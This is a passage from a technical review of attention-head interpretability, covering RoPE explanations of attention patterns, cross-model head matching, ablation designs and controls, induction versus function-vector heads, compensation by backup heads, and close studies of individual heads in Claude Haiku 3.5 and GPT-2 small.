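Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Attention Patterns Exist*, explain how such shapes can arise in current models. Their framework, called TAPPA, concerns models with rotary position embedding (RoPE), including Llama and Qwen. RoPE treats each query and key as a set of pairs of numbers, called channels, and rotates every pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. Some channels rotate quickly and others very slowly. The score between tokens t and i is a sum over channels:

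$$a_{t,i}=\sum_m \lVert q_t^{(m)}\rVert\,\lVert k_i^{(m)}\rVert\cos\big(\phi_{t,i}^{(m)}+(i-t)\,\theta_m\big)$$

Here q and k are the two-number parts of the query and key in channel m, φ is the angle between them before rotation, and θ is the channel's rotation speed. Position enters only through the distance i − t.

A vertical stripe appears if the queries change little from one token to the next and a slowly rotating channel dominates the sum. The query and the rotation then differ little between adjacent rows, so a column with a high score in one row also has a high score in the next. In one head with a clear stripe, Yang and colleagues found that a single slow channel supplied about 51% of the total weight at the sink.

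A diagonal pattern follows if both the queries and the keys change slowly. Moving one step down and one step right leaves the distance between the tokens the same, so the rotation is also the same. If no query or key is longer than L and none changes by more than ε from one token to the next, the score changes by at most 2Lε per step. With L = 10 and ε = 0.1, this bound is 2. The theorem shows that scores persist along a diagonal, but it doesn't identify which diagonal has high scores. The bound grows with every step, so it barely constrains the scores along a long diagonal unless the changes are tiny.

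Several parallel diagonals can appear if one fast channel dominates, because the cosine returns to the same value after a full rotation. The distance between the diagonals is

$$T=\frac{2\pi}{\theta_m}=2\pi\,c^{2m/d}$$

where c is a constant of the model and d is the number of entries in a key. Qwen2.5 has c = 1,000,000 and d = 128. In a head with a single diagonal, Yang and colleagues calculated a spacing of more than two million tokens for the dominant channel, so no repetition could appear. When they moved its large values to channels 2 and 5, parallel diagonals emerged. By the formula, these should be about 10 and 18 tokens apart. Reducing c to 100,000 shortens the second distance to about 15.

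The outer bands in one of Katzy and colleagues' clusters could come from a dominant RoPE channel instead of repeated code, since StarCoder2 uses RoPE. A dominant channel would put the bands at the same distance in every file, whereas the distance would vary between files if repeated code caused them.

Text that repeats at regular intervals can produce a fourth pattern. The attention map repeats every L tokens if queries and keys recur at that interval, as they might in rows of data, and a dominant RoPE channel completes a whole number of rotations over L tokens. This pattern depends on the text as well as on RoPE, so it would disappear on random tokens.

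To separate the effects of RoPE and query similarity on diagonals, Yang and colleagues altered a head with a nearly perfect diagonal. Its consecutive queries had an average cosine similarity of 0.99. When they removed RoPE, the diagonal broke into rough segments with vertical streaks. When they kept RoPE but resampled the order of the queries, the similarity fell to 0.97 and scattered bright spots appeared over the diagonal. Both factors therefore contributed to the diagonal in this head.

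The experiment also leaves unclear how widely the explanation applies. Average query similarity across heads was about 0.80 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.86 in Qwen2.5-7B, and Yang and colleagues take this as evidence that queries change slowly. But in the head they tested, a fall in similarity to 0.97 was enough to disturb the pattern. If the figures are comparable, queries in a typical head change far more than in the case the theorems describe.

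Yang and colleagues also argue that attention maps become unpredictable when consecutive queries differ a lot, as in retrieval heads. Examples from both models fit this, but the proof is weaker. Its lower bound on the change in scores is a multiple of the change in the query, minus a constant. When consecutive query vectors have the same norm, the constant is at least as large as that multiple, so the bound is never positive.

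If position explains an attention pattern, we cannot infer from its regular shape that the head responds to grammar or meaning. The pattern can still be useful. For example, induction heads depend on information copied by previous-token heads, which attend by position. A positional pattern can also be a product of training, because the model had to learn weights that keep its queries steady.

### Finding the same pattern in another model

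A pattern that appears in separately trained models is unlikely to be an accident of one training run. To test for this, researchers need to know which heads to compare, but layer and head indices don't show which heads correspond. A layer adds up the outputs of its heads, so swapping two heads within a layer, along with their weights, doesn't change what the model computes. Layers have a fixed order, but models differ in depth and can do similar work in different layers.

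*LEMON* (Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues, 2026) showed that heads with the same layer and head number can behave differently in Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, which both have 32 layers of 32 heads. For one hallucinated token, the study measured how much each head attended to the prompt compared with the newly generated text. The correlation between the two models across the 1,024 pairs of heads was 0.04. For example, head 13 in layer 30 was close to the maximum in Llama and close to zero in Mistral. Other hallucinated tokens showed the same mismatch.

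Shuffling heads within layers cannot fully explain a correlation this close to zero. If corresponding layers had similar averages, those averages would still produce some correlation, so the layers apparently do not line up on this measure either. The result shows only that researchers must match heads by what they do, and the models may still have similar heads.

Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026), in *Which Attention Heads Are Like the Human Head?*, used fixed templates. They tested 17 models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, on sequences such as AAABAAA, in which the next item is B. They began with the 20 heads in Llama-3.1-70B whose outputs most resembled recordings of human brain activity during the same task. Clustering these heads by their attention to the seven visible items revealed two distinctive profiles. "Repetition" heads attended more to repeated items, and "novelty" heads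 attended more to the item that appeared only once.

The researchers averaged each cluster into a template and then applied both templates unchanged to every head in all 17 models. A head matched if its profile had a correlation above 0.5 with the template. These are the averages over the models:

| Profile | Share of the 20 most brain-like heads | Share of all heads |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | 22.6% | 17.5% |
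| Novelty | 44.4% | 46.7% |
| Neither | 32.9% | not given |

Among brain-like heads, repetition heads were only slightly over-represented, by about one head in 20, and novelty heads were no more common than in the model as a whole. The profiles clearly recur, but a template that fits almost half of all heads is not very selective. Heads that matched one template also tended to score low on the other (correlation −0.83), so the two may describe opposite ends of one scale rather than separate types.

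Pinier and colleagues also clustered the 20 most brain-like heads in each model without using the templates, then compared the three largest clusters with the templates. In all 17 models, at least one cluster resembled the novelty profile, and in 13 models, at least one resembled the repetition profile.

Some matches would occur even if the clusters were arbitrary. If each cluster matched a template as often as a single brain-like head does, about 14 models would have a novelty cluster and about 9 would have a repetition cluster. Averaging over a cluster also removes noise, which could raise these expected counts. The observed counts of 17 and 13 are therefore better evidence than the templates alone, but less striking than they first appear.

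The 17 models are not independent tests, because the templates came from one of them and most of the others are versions of Llama or Qwen, some fine-tuned from the same base model. Wu and colleagues found that fine-tuning largely preserves retrieval heads, so a match between a base model and its fine-tuned version adds little evidence of recurrence. Matches between separately trained families are stronger evidence, though Pinier and colleagues caution that heads with similar profiles do not necessarily perform the same computation.

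## Interventions: testing whether the model uses the pattern

A pattern can recur across heads, texts and models without affecting the models' predictions. To test whether it has an effect, researchers change a head's attention or output and measure how the model's predictions change. The results depend heavily on the test's design, as shown by a 2019 debate over whether attention weights explain predictions at all.

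### Do attention weights explain predictions?

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) studied recurrent networks, which process a text word by word and update an internal state at each word. A single attention layer weighted these states to predict, for example, whether a film review was positive. Jain and Wallace reasoned that if the weights explain a prediction, different weights should change it. They shuffled the weights for each text 100 times, then searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but left the prediction almost unchanged.

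"Attention is not Explanation" shows that a network's attention can often be moved to different words with almost no change in its prediction. For one scathing review, the network attended strongly to "waste" and gave a probability of 0.01 that the review was positive. Moving the attention to other words, mainly "was", left the probability at 0.01.

This is unsurprising because the prediction depends on a weighted average of one score per state, which a final function turns into a probability. If every state has a score of −4.6, the average is −4.6 and the probability is 0.01 whatever the weights are. States can have similar scores because each one may contain information about the whole review. Jain and Wallace suspected that the states mixed information from different words in this way. On film reviews, the weights had a rank correlation of only about 0.37 with a gradient-based measure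 of each word's importance, compared with about 0.65 in a simpler network that processed each word separately.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that changing the weights after training separates them from the network that learned to produce them. The search also had a lot of freedom, because it could adjust an average of 179 weights per film review to reproduce a single number. Wiegreffe and Pinter first checked whether the networks needed attention. With equal weights throughout training, F1 for sorting news articles fell only from 0.964 to 0.960, so that task could not settle whether attention explains a model's predictions. For detecting diabetes in hospital records, F1 fell from 0.775 to 0.706.

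They then succeeded in training complete networks to make the same predictions with different attention, although this was harder than changing the weights one text at a time. On film reviews, one such network had very different weights from the original but a similar F1 (0.906, compared with 0.902). They also used weights to guide a simple network that saw each word in isolation. The original weights gave an F1 of 0.905, equal weights gave 0.863, and weights from an adversarial network gave 0.700. The original weights therefore contained useful information about which words mattered.

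Both sides accept that a network can reach the same prediction with different attention, but they disagree about whether an explanation has to be the only possible one. Neither study tested transformers, but two of their points also apply to attention heads. A large weight does not show that the attended token affected the output, and a test that changes the weights needs a baseline. The mixing problem applies too, because after the first layer the vector at "waste" also contains information that earlier heads copied from other words.

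### Four ways to change a head

In a transformer, researchers can remove a head's whole output or change only its attention map. The usual designs answer different questions:

| Intervention | What the researcher does | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | Sets the head's output to zero | What does the model lose if the head adds nothing? |
| Mean ablation | Replaces the output with its average over many texts | Does it matter that the output varies with the text? |
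| Blocking the attention pattern | Changes where the head attends but keeps its OV circuit | Does it matter where the head attends? |
| Patching | Inserts the head's output from another text | Does the head carry the information that distinguishes the two texts? |

Suppose a head adds 3.0 to the logit of the right answer on one prompt, 2.5 on average over many texts, and 0.5 on a similar prompt with a different answer. Counting only the head's direct effect, zero ablation lowers the logit by 3.0, mean ablation by 0.5, and patching from the similar prompt by 2.5. All three numbers are correct because each compares the head with a different baseline. The head contributes a lot on this prompt, but only slightly more than it does on average.

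There are several ways to block a pattern. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) makes a head spread its attention evenly, so the fifth token gives 0.2 to each of the five tokens it can attend to. Attention knockout blocks only chosen tokens, by setting their scores to −∞ before softmax. If a head gives three tokens weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, blocking the first changes the weights to 0, 0.75 and 0.25. The head then copies more from the other two tokens, which may itself impair the model. Like these methods, Hayes and colleagues' programs changed only the attention maps.

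Olsson and colleagues used another variant, removing heads while keeping the attention maps fixed. This isolates a head's direct contribution to the output, but it misses a previous-token head's effect on an induction head, which works by changing the induction head's attention map.

### A matched-random control

Removing any part of a model can make it worse. To show that particular heads matter, researchers compare the effect of removing them with the effect of removing the same number of randomly chosen heads from the same layers. Matching the layers is important because some are much more sensitive to damage than others.

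Yongzhong Xu's *Spectral Probe-Circuits* contains a clear example. Xu trained a model with 51 million parameters on simple stories, some of which stated a secret code word and later asked for it. Four of the 16 heads in the first layer attended strongly to the code word. Removing them had these effects:

| Heads removed from the first layer | Code words retrieved | Prediction loss on ordinary text |
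|---|---|---|
| None | 84.3% | 1.71 |
| The four candidates | 15.1% | 1.82 |
| Four other heads | 84.7% | 1.80 |
| All 16 | 12.9% | 3.96 |

Removing the four candidate heads and removing the four control heads each damaged general prediction slightly and by about the same amount, but only removing the candidates reduced retrieval. This rules out general damage as the cause of the drop in retrieval. Removing the other 12 heads along with the candidates hardly reduced retrieval any further.

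### Induction heads and learning from examples

In 2024, Joy Crosbie and Ekaterina Shutova applied this design to larger models in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*. They tested whether induction heads help a model learn a task from examples in its prompt. In one task, the examples labelled letter sequences such as "X H X H" as "Foo" and random sequences as "Bar", and the model had to label a new sequence. Another task used the same labels for pairs of words, such as a fruit followed by an animal.

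They ranked heads by prefix-matching score and used mean ablation on the top 1% and 3%, roughly 10 and 31 heads in Llama-3-8B and 23 and 69 in InternLM2-20B. The random heads came from the same layers. With ten examples in the prompt, accuracy changed as follows (guessing would give 50%):

| Model and task | Intact | Top 1% removed | Random 1% | Top 3% removed | Random 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
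| Llama, repeated letters | 91.3% | 59.7% | 85.9% | 51.5% | 79.7% |
| Llama, word pairs | 99.4% | 96.2% | 99.3% | 69.4% | 98.3% |
| InternLM, repeated letters | 88.1% | 73.4% | 86.9% | 72.5% | 84.1% |
| InternLM, word pairs | 95.6% | 90.0% | 94.6% | 89.1% | 96.3% |

Experiments on ordinary language tasks measured how much ten examples improved accuracy over none. When Llama had to judge whether a sentence was subjective, removing the top 1% of heads cut this improvement by 63.8%, compared with 11.8% for random heads. On the hate speech task, removing the top heads did no more harm than removing random ones.

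Crosbie and Shutova also used attention knockout to stop the same heads from attending to tokens that followed earlier tokens similar to the current one. On the repeated-letter task, blocking this pattern in the top 3% of heads reduced Llama's accuracy to 58.7%, a slightly smaller drop than removing the heads caused. It reduced InternLM's accuracy to 61.2%, a larger drop than removing them caused. They conclude that the heads depend on this pattern. But the blocked tokens included the labels, which the model needs for the task, and the study reports no control that blocks the same tokens in random heads. InternLM's accuracy may also have fallen further because a head copies unwanted information when it can't attend to its usual target.

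Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, found that a different type of head, the function-vector head, could account for much of this effect. Its output represents the task itself, such as "capitalise the word". To find these heads, they averaged each head's output over prompts with correct examples, patched that average into prompts with shuffled answers, and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose.

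One study compared the top 2% of heads by induction score with the top 2% by function-vector score in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. In seven models, no head was in both groups. However, function-vector heads typically ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction. Removing the top 10% of heads by induction score would therefore remove many function-vector heads too.

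Yin and Steinhardt separated the effects of induction heads and function-vector heads by removing heads of one type while sparing the top heads of the other. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads this way lowered accuracy on tasks with ten examples about as little as removing random heads did. Removing function-vector heads still lowered it substantially. In the smallest model, the two types mattered about equally.

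This weakens the earlier conclusion, because Crosbie and Shutova did not check whether the heads they removed were also function-vector heads. It does not overturn their results on letter sequences, which Yin and Steinhardt did not test. The comparison also somewhat favours function-vector heads, because researchers select them for their effect on answers in tasks with examples, but select induction heads only for where they attend. Yin and Steinhardt chose the heads on some tasks and tested them on others, which reduces this advantage but may not remove it.

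The choice of measure explains another part of the disagreement. Olsson and colleagues measured learning from context by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. On that measure, removing induction heads did more damage than removing function-vector heads in models with more than 345 million parameters, although the gap narrowed as models got larger.

The measure can also improve when a model gets worse. Suppose the loss is 3.0 at token 50 and 2.6 at token 500, a difference of 0.4. If removing a head raises these losses to 3.4 and 2.8, the difference grows to 0.6. Olsson and colleagues observed such increases for most heads other than induction heads. They suggest that the model can predict some tokens either in the normal way or from context, so context helps more when the normal way is damaged.

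A higher induction score also does not mean that a model depends more on its induction heads. Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, added repeated random sequences to the training text of models with up to a billion parameters. Induction scores rose, but removing the top 2% of induction heads in each layer hurt learning from examples most in the models trained only on natural text. Sabry and Belz suggest that the extra training spread induction over more heads, making each one easier to replace.

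### Xu's three-step procedure

*Spectral Probe-Circuits* combines a search for specialised heads with a template score and an ablation test:

1. **Rank heads by how varied their outputs are.** Xu collects each head's output on many texts at several points in training and measures how many directions it covers. A head that always writes in the same direction scores 1, and one that uses four directions equally scores 4. Heads with high scores over much of training rank highest.
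2. **Screen heads for a named pattern.** A selectivity score compares a head's attention to the expected target with its attention elsewhere. A head needs a score of 30 to belong to a class, 50 to join the group tested for induction and 100 to join the previous-token group. As a noise floor, Xu computes the induction score for random target positions 500 times per model.
3. **Remove the selected heads together.** Xu sets their outputs to zero and compares the result with removing random heads, and then all heads, from the same layers.

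The measure of variety in the first step comes from the singular values σ of the matrix of outputs:

$$\mathrm{PR}=\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\log p_i\Big),\qquad p_i=\frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sum_j\sigma_j^2}$$

This ranking alone does not identify induction heads. In Pythia 410M, only 3 of the 11 heads that passed the induction screen were among the top 30. Xu therefore screens every head in models with strong attention sinks.

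The reported selectivity scores do not match the published formula. The formula divides the attention to the target by an even share, so no score on Xu's 256-token texts can exceed 255, yet the paper reports an induction score of 681 and a previous-token score of 98 million. Xu probably divided by the head's actual average attention to the other tokens, which can be tiny. If so, the threshold score of 50 corresponds to a weight of about 0.16 on the target, not 0.20. That threshold is still far above the noise floor, which was below 2 in every model Xu checked.

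For the induction test, Xu used 2,000 sequences in which a random pair "A B" appeared once among filler and A appeared again at the end. A prediction was correct only if the model ranked B first. These are the results for three models with about a billion active parameters:

| Model | Heads removed | Correct before | Correct after | Correct after removing random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 3 | 81 (4.05%) | 5 (0.25%) | 88 (4.40%) |
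| OLMo 1B | 3 | 20 (1.00%) | 1 (0.05%) | 44 (2.20%) |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 4 | 96 (4.80%) | 0 (0%) | 26 (1.30%) |

Removing the eight or nine heads in each model's previous-token group also reduced accuracy to between 0% and 0.3%. This fits the two-head mechanism behind induction.

### Low baselines and a share that is not conserved

The models failed on at least 95% of the sequences before Xu removed anything. Their few successes were not luck, since random guessing among the roughly 9,900 possible tokens would be right about 0.2 times in 2,000. The drops for Pythia and OLMo are also too large to be sampling noise. But the test covers only the rare cases where induction was strong enough to make B the top prediction. A single earlier match is weak evidence for B, so the heads may often have raised its probability without ranking it first. The change in B's logit would be a more sensitive measure.

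Xu did measure the logit when testing OLMoE on natural text. Removing the four induction heads lowered it 13.5 times as much as removing random heads. This is better evidence than the table, where the model lost 96 predictions when the induction heads were removed and 70 when random heads were removed. Xu attributes the losses from random removal to other heads in those layers that contribute to induction.

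The random control is unreliable in Pythia 1B. When Xu matched random sets to a larger group of induction heads, one set raised accuracy from 4% to 36%. Eight more sets gave results between 0.65% and 28.3%, and Xu found no consistent explanation. Xu recommends at least five random sets if the first gives a large or unexpected result, and considers one enough if the effect is small. But a small effect from one set cannot show that other sets would also have small effects.

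The second weak point is the claim that a "conserved" 17–19% of heads do identifiable specialised work. Xu classified only the top-ranked 20.8% of heads in each model (30 of 144 in two models and 80 of 384 in the third), so the share could not have been higher. Between 81% and 93% of these heads received a label, which gives the 17–19%. The three models also range from 124 to 410 million parameters, which is a factor of 3.3, not the claimed eight.

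The 17–19% includes only first-token heads in the top 80. Without this limit, the share would be much larger, since Xu reports elsewhere in the paper that at least 70% of heads in Pythia 410M qualify as first-token heads by the same threshold.

As an independent check, Xu counted the heads whose induction score exceeded the 99th percentile of the noise floor. Their share was 18.1% in Pythia 160M and 18.5% in Pythia 410M, but 25.8% in Pythia 1B, 4.7% in OLMo 1B and 27.3% in OLMoE. Xu therefore limits the claim to models of the same family and similar scale. Even the similar figures for Pythia 160M and 410M are weak support, because they measure above-noise attention to one target rather than membership in any of six classes.

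### The same pattern with different effects

The procedure gives more informative results on a task the models can do. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, tested the name-completion task, in which a sentence that mentions Mary once and John twice should end with "Mary". One screen selected five heads whose attention at the end of the sentence favoured the right answer, and another selected five that favoured the repeated name. This time Xu used mean ablation and ten random sets per test. The table gives changes in accuracy in percentage points, with the average and standard deviation for the random sets:

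| Model | Intact accuracy | Heads attending to the answer | Random heads | Heads attending to the repeated name | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 90.4% | +7 | +2.7 ± 4.0 | −33 | −4.4 ± 7.3 |
| OLMo 1B | 87.8% | −17 | −9.6 ± 8.8 | −32 | −6.6 ± 9.3 |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 58.6% | −18 | −0.5 ± 5.1 | +1 | −10.6 ± 13.5 |

The same attention pattern occurs in all three models, but only some of them depend on it. Removing previous-token heads reduced accuracy by 82 points in Pythia but raised it by 6 points in OLMo and 26 in OLMoE. In Pythia, heads that attend to the right answer were not needed to produce it.

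In OLMo, the first random set was a misleading control. It raised accuracy by 5 points, which led Xu to describe the contrast with the repeated-name heads as "essentially infinite". The effect of targeting those heads was 4.8 times as large as the average effect of the ten random sets.

### Why removing a head may change nothing

Removing a head can have a small effect either because the model does not use it or because something else makes up for its absence. In the code-word model, removing the four candidate heads one at a time lowered accuracy by 1, 4, 7 and 25 points, a total of 37. Removing all four together lowered it by 69 points, so testing only single heads would have underestimated the group's effect by almost half.

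Some heads become important only after others are removed. GPT-2 small has three main heads that copy the name in sentences like the one about Mary and John, and eight documented backup heads that can take over. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) first ranked heads by the effect of removing each one from the intact model. This ranked a backup head above another head only 60% of the time, where chance is 50%. When it instead removed the three main heads first and ranked the remaining heads by how much their importance grew, the figure rose to 94%.

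*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) measured how much the rest of a model makes up for lost heads. When ten retrieval heads were removed from GPT-2 XL, other components restored 0.97 logits of the right answer's lead, roughly a fifth of the original. Heads that normally suppress copied tokens accounted for 0.32 of this because they had less to suppress. The net response of the remaining heads and feed-forward layers accounted for another 0.51. The model also compensated when the retrieval heads were kept but their weights were stored less precisely.

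Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute that such components switch on to repair the damage. They argue that many are counterweights, which always oppose the removed signal and stop opposing it when it disappears. To test this, they varied a signal's strength λ from its normal value, +1, to the value it takes on a matching prompt with the opposite answer, −1. A later component's contribution to the right answer then followed a straight line:

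$$E(\lambda)=\text{own}+\gamma\lambda$$

The term "own" is the component's contribution when the signal is neutral. For a counterweight, γ is negative. With own = 0.5 and γ = −1.5, a component lowers the right answer's lead by 1.0 in the normal model and raises it by 0.5 when λ is 0. An ordinary ablation would therefore make the component look like a backup that the ablation had activated.

Across four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, 68 of the 81 components tested followed such a line, and 52 of them were counterweights. Most of the evidence is from a task of judging whether statements are true, and the signals came from one or two neurons per model instead of attention heads. But in GPT-2 small's name task, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed the law, and all seven were counterweights.

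A null result means different things under the two explanations. If a backup component takes over only after the head is removed, the model may have relied heavily on that head. If another component was already cancelling the head's output and cancels less after the removal, the head's own contribution was large, but the pair had little net effect even before the removal.

A null result can also come from the choice of measure. Removing the repeated-name heads from OLMoE reduced the right name's lead over the wrong one from 3.95 logits to 0.95, but accuracy barely changed because the right name usually still scored higher.

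### Why removing a head may change too much

A large effect can instead overstate the head's role. Later layers learned to work with the head's normal outputs, and deleting the head can give them inputs that never occurred in training. In the earlier example, the head added 3.0 to the right answer's logit on one prompt and 0.5 on its partner. On Ahmad and colleagues' scale, these values are +1 and −1. Mean ablation sets the contribution to 2.5, which is +0.6 on that scale. Zero ablation gives −1.4, which is beyond the value for the opposite answer, so it does more than remove the information that distinguishes the prompts.

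Yin and Steinhardt chose mean ablation for this reason, and their main result also held with zero ablation. But an average can be a value the head never produces. If a head writes +1 on half of all texts and −1 on the rest, its average is 0.

Removing random heads shows how much damage can occur that is unrelated to the pattern under study. Xu tested whether models could continue sequences such as the days of the week. In OLMo 1B, removing five heads selected for attending to the current token lowered accuracy by 81 points, but removing random heads from the same early layers lowered it by 57.5 on average. In Pythia 1B, removing the selected heads lowered accuracy by 38 points, and removing random heads lowered it by 21 on average, with a standard deviation of 29.5, so the selected heads did no more damage than many random sets would. The risk of unrelated damage grows with the number of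 heads removed, which is one reason for caution about the collapse that Katzy and colleagues saw when they deleted hundreds of heads from StarCoder2.

Changing a signal gradually within its normal range avoids putting the model in the most unfamiliar states. Ahmad and colleagues fitted lines to the effects at three strengths and used them to predict the effects at two others. The predictions explained 65% to 91% of the variation, depending on the model. The response levelled off beyond the normal range, and the lines no longer applied. The method needs pairs of prompts that differ only in the relevant fact, which are easy to write for true and false statements but not for a head whose function is still unknown.

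## Close study of single heads compared with automatic labels

Researchers need some idea of what a head does before they can write prompts that isolate its function. An automatic scan can suggest a function by labelling the head, and a person can check the label by studying the head closely. Nobody appears to have scanned a large set of heads and had people study the same heads independently to measure how often the two methods agree. The evidence on agreement comes from detailed studies of a few heads, a survey of one small model, and attempts to get language models to repeat published analyses.

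### Four heads in Claude Haiku 3.5

Luger and colleagues built HeadVis, an interactive tool for studying single heads, and used it on four heads in Claude Haiku 3.5. A researcher can browse where a head attends most strongly across many texts and run the head on new sentences. HeadVis can also split an attention score into contributions from pairs of features, one at the attending token and one at the attended token. These features resemble those in Friedman and colleagues' rules. A similar breakdown shows what the head copies.

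The researchers first looked for induction heads by computing the induction score on ordinary text instead of random tokens. High-scoring heads in early layers often copied literally, while those in middle layers matched more loosely. Some matched a word with its translation or antonym, some matched "aunt" with "uncle", and some matched the first item of one list with the first item of another. For the head that attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream", the feature breakdown revealed the rhyme. The strongest feature pair combined an "-ea" sound at the end of a line with a line break after an "ee" sound.

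The attention map shows this only as attention to a line break. The induction score counts it as a miss because "gleam" had not appeared before. A scan would probably still flag the head, because it also performs ordinary induction, but would understate how much of the head's attention follows an induction rule. Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, in *Progress on Attention*, an informal update from Anthropic, also report induction on surnames, on words for directions, and on syllables in words that start with C or K.

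Earlier work had found that the second head computes the width of a line, partly by attending from one line break to the previous one. The researchers browsed its attention on ordinary text and found two more behaviours. The model's tokenizer splits the years from 1000 to 1999 into two tokens, and in "1776" the head attends from "776" to "1". It also attends between the pieces of long words, such as from "ability" to "interpret". These three behaviours accounted for most of the examples the researchers saw. Principal component analysis placed them in separate clusters, whether applied to the head's queries, keys or outputs.

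A scan of attention maps could not have distinguished the head's behaviour on years from its behaviour on split words, because in both cases the head attends to the previous token. It might have labelled the head a weak previous-token head because of these two behaviours, and a weak duplicate-token head because a line break attends to an earlier line break. Those labels would have left out the years, split words and line widths.

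The researchers' own analysis also missed a limit on which years the head handled. The examples and the feature breakdown both suggested that it handled every year from 1000 to 1999, but when Luger and colleagues tried different years in the same sentence, the head attended strongly only for years up to 1986. They do not explain the cut-off.

Earlier work had described the third head as an "answer selection" head, which finds the correct option in a multiple-choice question and copies its label. But none of the head's strongest examples in HeadVis was a multiple-choice question. The maps gave only a vague idea of what the head did, and principal component analysis produced one continuous cloud of points.

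The feature breakdown was more informative. On multiple-choice questions, a feature indicating that the model was about to answer matched a feature for the correct answer. The head used different features when the model classified sentiment or continued a dialogue, but they had similar roles. In each case, one feature marked content as relevant, and the other indicated that the model was about to produce content with that mark.

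To see whether these were all one behaviour, the researchers compared features after applying the head's key weights. The "correct answer" feature was now close to other features for relevant content, though they had pointed in almost unrelated directions before. For the line-width head, the features closest to a year feature were all about years. Luger and colleagues' best guess is that the answer selection head has one general behaviour, but they checked only a handful of examples and have no description of it precise enough to test.

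An automatic scan of multiple-choice questions would have labeled this head an answer head, but a scan of ordinary text would probably have grouped it with the heads that attend to distant content words, or left it unclassified.

For the fourth head, the tokens that gave and received the most attention were mostly places, with some people and sports teams. This suggests that the head links related places. In one example that did not fit, "Knicks" attended to "Kidd" and "Nets" did not, although Jason Kidd is best known as a Nets player. The researchers then wrote sentences with one item that did not belong. In one of them, "Madrid" attended to Messi, who never played for Real Madrid, rather than to Modrić, who did.

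They tested this on 185 sentences that listed five cities and said all were in one country, though one was not. In 98% of the sentences, the country attended more to the foreign city than to any of its own, compared with 20% if a city were picked at random. The head's weights showed the same reversal. Before the weights were applied, the vectors for a country and its own cities had an average cosine similarity of +0.17. Afterwards, the similarity between the country's query and its cities' keys was −0.47, compared with +0.01 for cities in other countries. A scan that recorded only which tokens attend to which would have identified the right topic but probably the wrong relation.

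The head's ordinary examples remained unclear even after this discovery. Some were not about places, and in others, the head attended between places in the same region with no odd one out. Luger and colleagues think they have isolated only part of what the head does with places. The 98% figure measures how reliably the head behaves in one kind of sentence, not how much of its attention the rule explains.

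### A pattern that the rules left out

A 2023 study measured how much of one head's attention a set of simple rules could cover. The head was in the second layer of a four-layer model with attention layers but no feed-forward layers. The researchers ran the model on 5,000 samples of web text and code and collected about five million rows from the head's attention maps. Their rules labelled a row with a behaviour if that behaviour accounted for at least 95% of the row's attention. The main behaviours were attending to a few previous tokens, induction, a mixture of the two, and inactivity, meaning attention to the start and end markers.

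Attention to previous tokens was the most common behaviour overall. But for two tokens that each consist of a line break and some indentation, the rules left about 87% of the rows unclassified. The researchers believed that most of these rows fit a pattern they had not written a rule for, in which the token attends to an earlier line break with deeper indentation.

They wrote prompts for three behaviours and made the head attend only to the start marker at the position where the behaviour occurs:

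| Behaviour | Prompts | Correct top prediction, before → after | Probability of the right token, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction | 120 | 93% → 25% | 0.28 → 0.09 |
| Deeper indentation | 50 | 100% → 4% | 0.55 → 0.11 |
| Previous tokens | 50 | 100% → 80% | 0.87 → 0.40 |

The pattern without a label had the largest effect on accuracy. Changing the head's attention at other positions in the same prompts had little effect, so general damage cannot explain the results. However, the researchers wrote the prompts to bring out each behaviour, so the table does not show how often the model depends on the head in ordinary text.

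### A survey of every head in GPT-2 small

To examine all 144 heads in GPT-2 small, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, looked at what each head writes. They trained one sparse autoencoder per layer on the outputs of its 12 heads, joined end to end. Each feature d is therefore a list of numbers with one section for each head. The researchers attributed feature i to head k according to the length of that head's section:

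$$h_{i,k}=\frac{\lVert d_{i,k}\rVert}{\sum_{j=1}^{12}\lVert d_{i,j}\rVert}$$

If one head's section has length 0.6 and the other 11 have length 0.05 each, the first head's share is 0.6 / 1.15 = 0.52. An even split would give each head 0.083.

For every head, one of the researchers inspected the ten features with the highest shares, using texts that activated them, and judged whether they were related:

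| Judgement | Heads | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All ten features related | 14 | 9.7% |
| Related, with one or two exceptions | 8 | 5.6% |
| Two clear groups | 4 | 2.8% |
| Several unrelated behaviours | 118 | 81.9% |

The paper's abstract estimates that at least 90% of heads have several unrelated roles. That figure includes every head outside the first row, even the eight with only one or two exceptions.

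Kissane and colleagues call their method a rough heuristic. When a head's top ten features are related, they consider this only weak evidence that the head has a single role, because its other roles may appear further down the ranking. They consider unrelated features enough to rule out a single role, so they treat their estimate of how many heads have more than one role as a lower bound.

Whether a head's features are related depends on how broadly one describes them. All ten features of one head in layer 5 responded to the general topic of a text, and the annotator classed the head as having several roles because some of the topics were unrelated. The head could equally be classed as a general "context" head. The answer selection head in Claude Haiku 3.5 might also be classed as having several roles, since different features are active on each of its tasks. Luger and colleagues also point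 out that methods of this kind split a copying head into many features, because each feature can write in only one direction.

The estimate also assumes that the ranking picks the right features. Ten features drawn at random from a layer would usually look unrelated, so a poor ranking would produce a high count of polysemantic heads. One could test for this by also showing the annotator random sets of features, without revealing which sets were random.

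Other checks support the method. The annotator mostly did not know which heads earlier researchers had studied, but still identified previous-token and duplicate-token heads and two of the three known induction heads in layers 5 and 6. The features of one head in layer 10 suggested that it repeats a digit from earlier in the text and also completes web addresses, which are unrelated tasks. The researchers wrote prompts for both tasks and removed each head in the layer in turn. Removing this head increased the prediction loss the most on both tasks.

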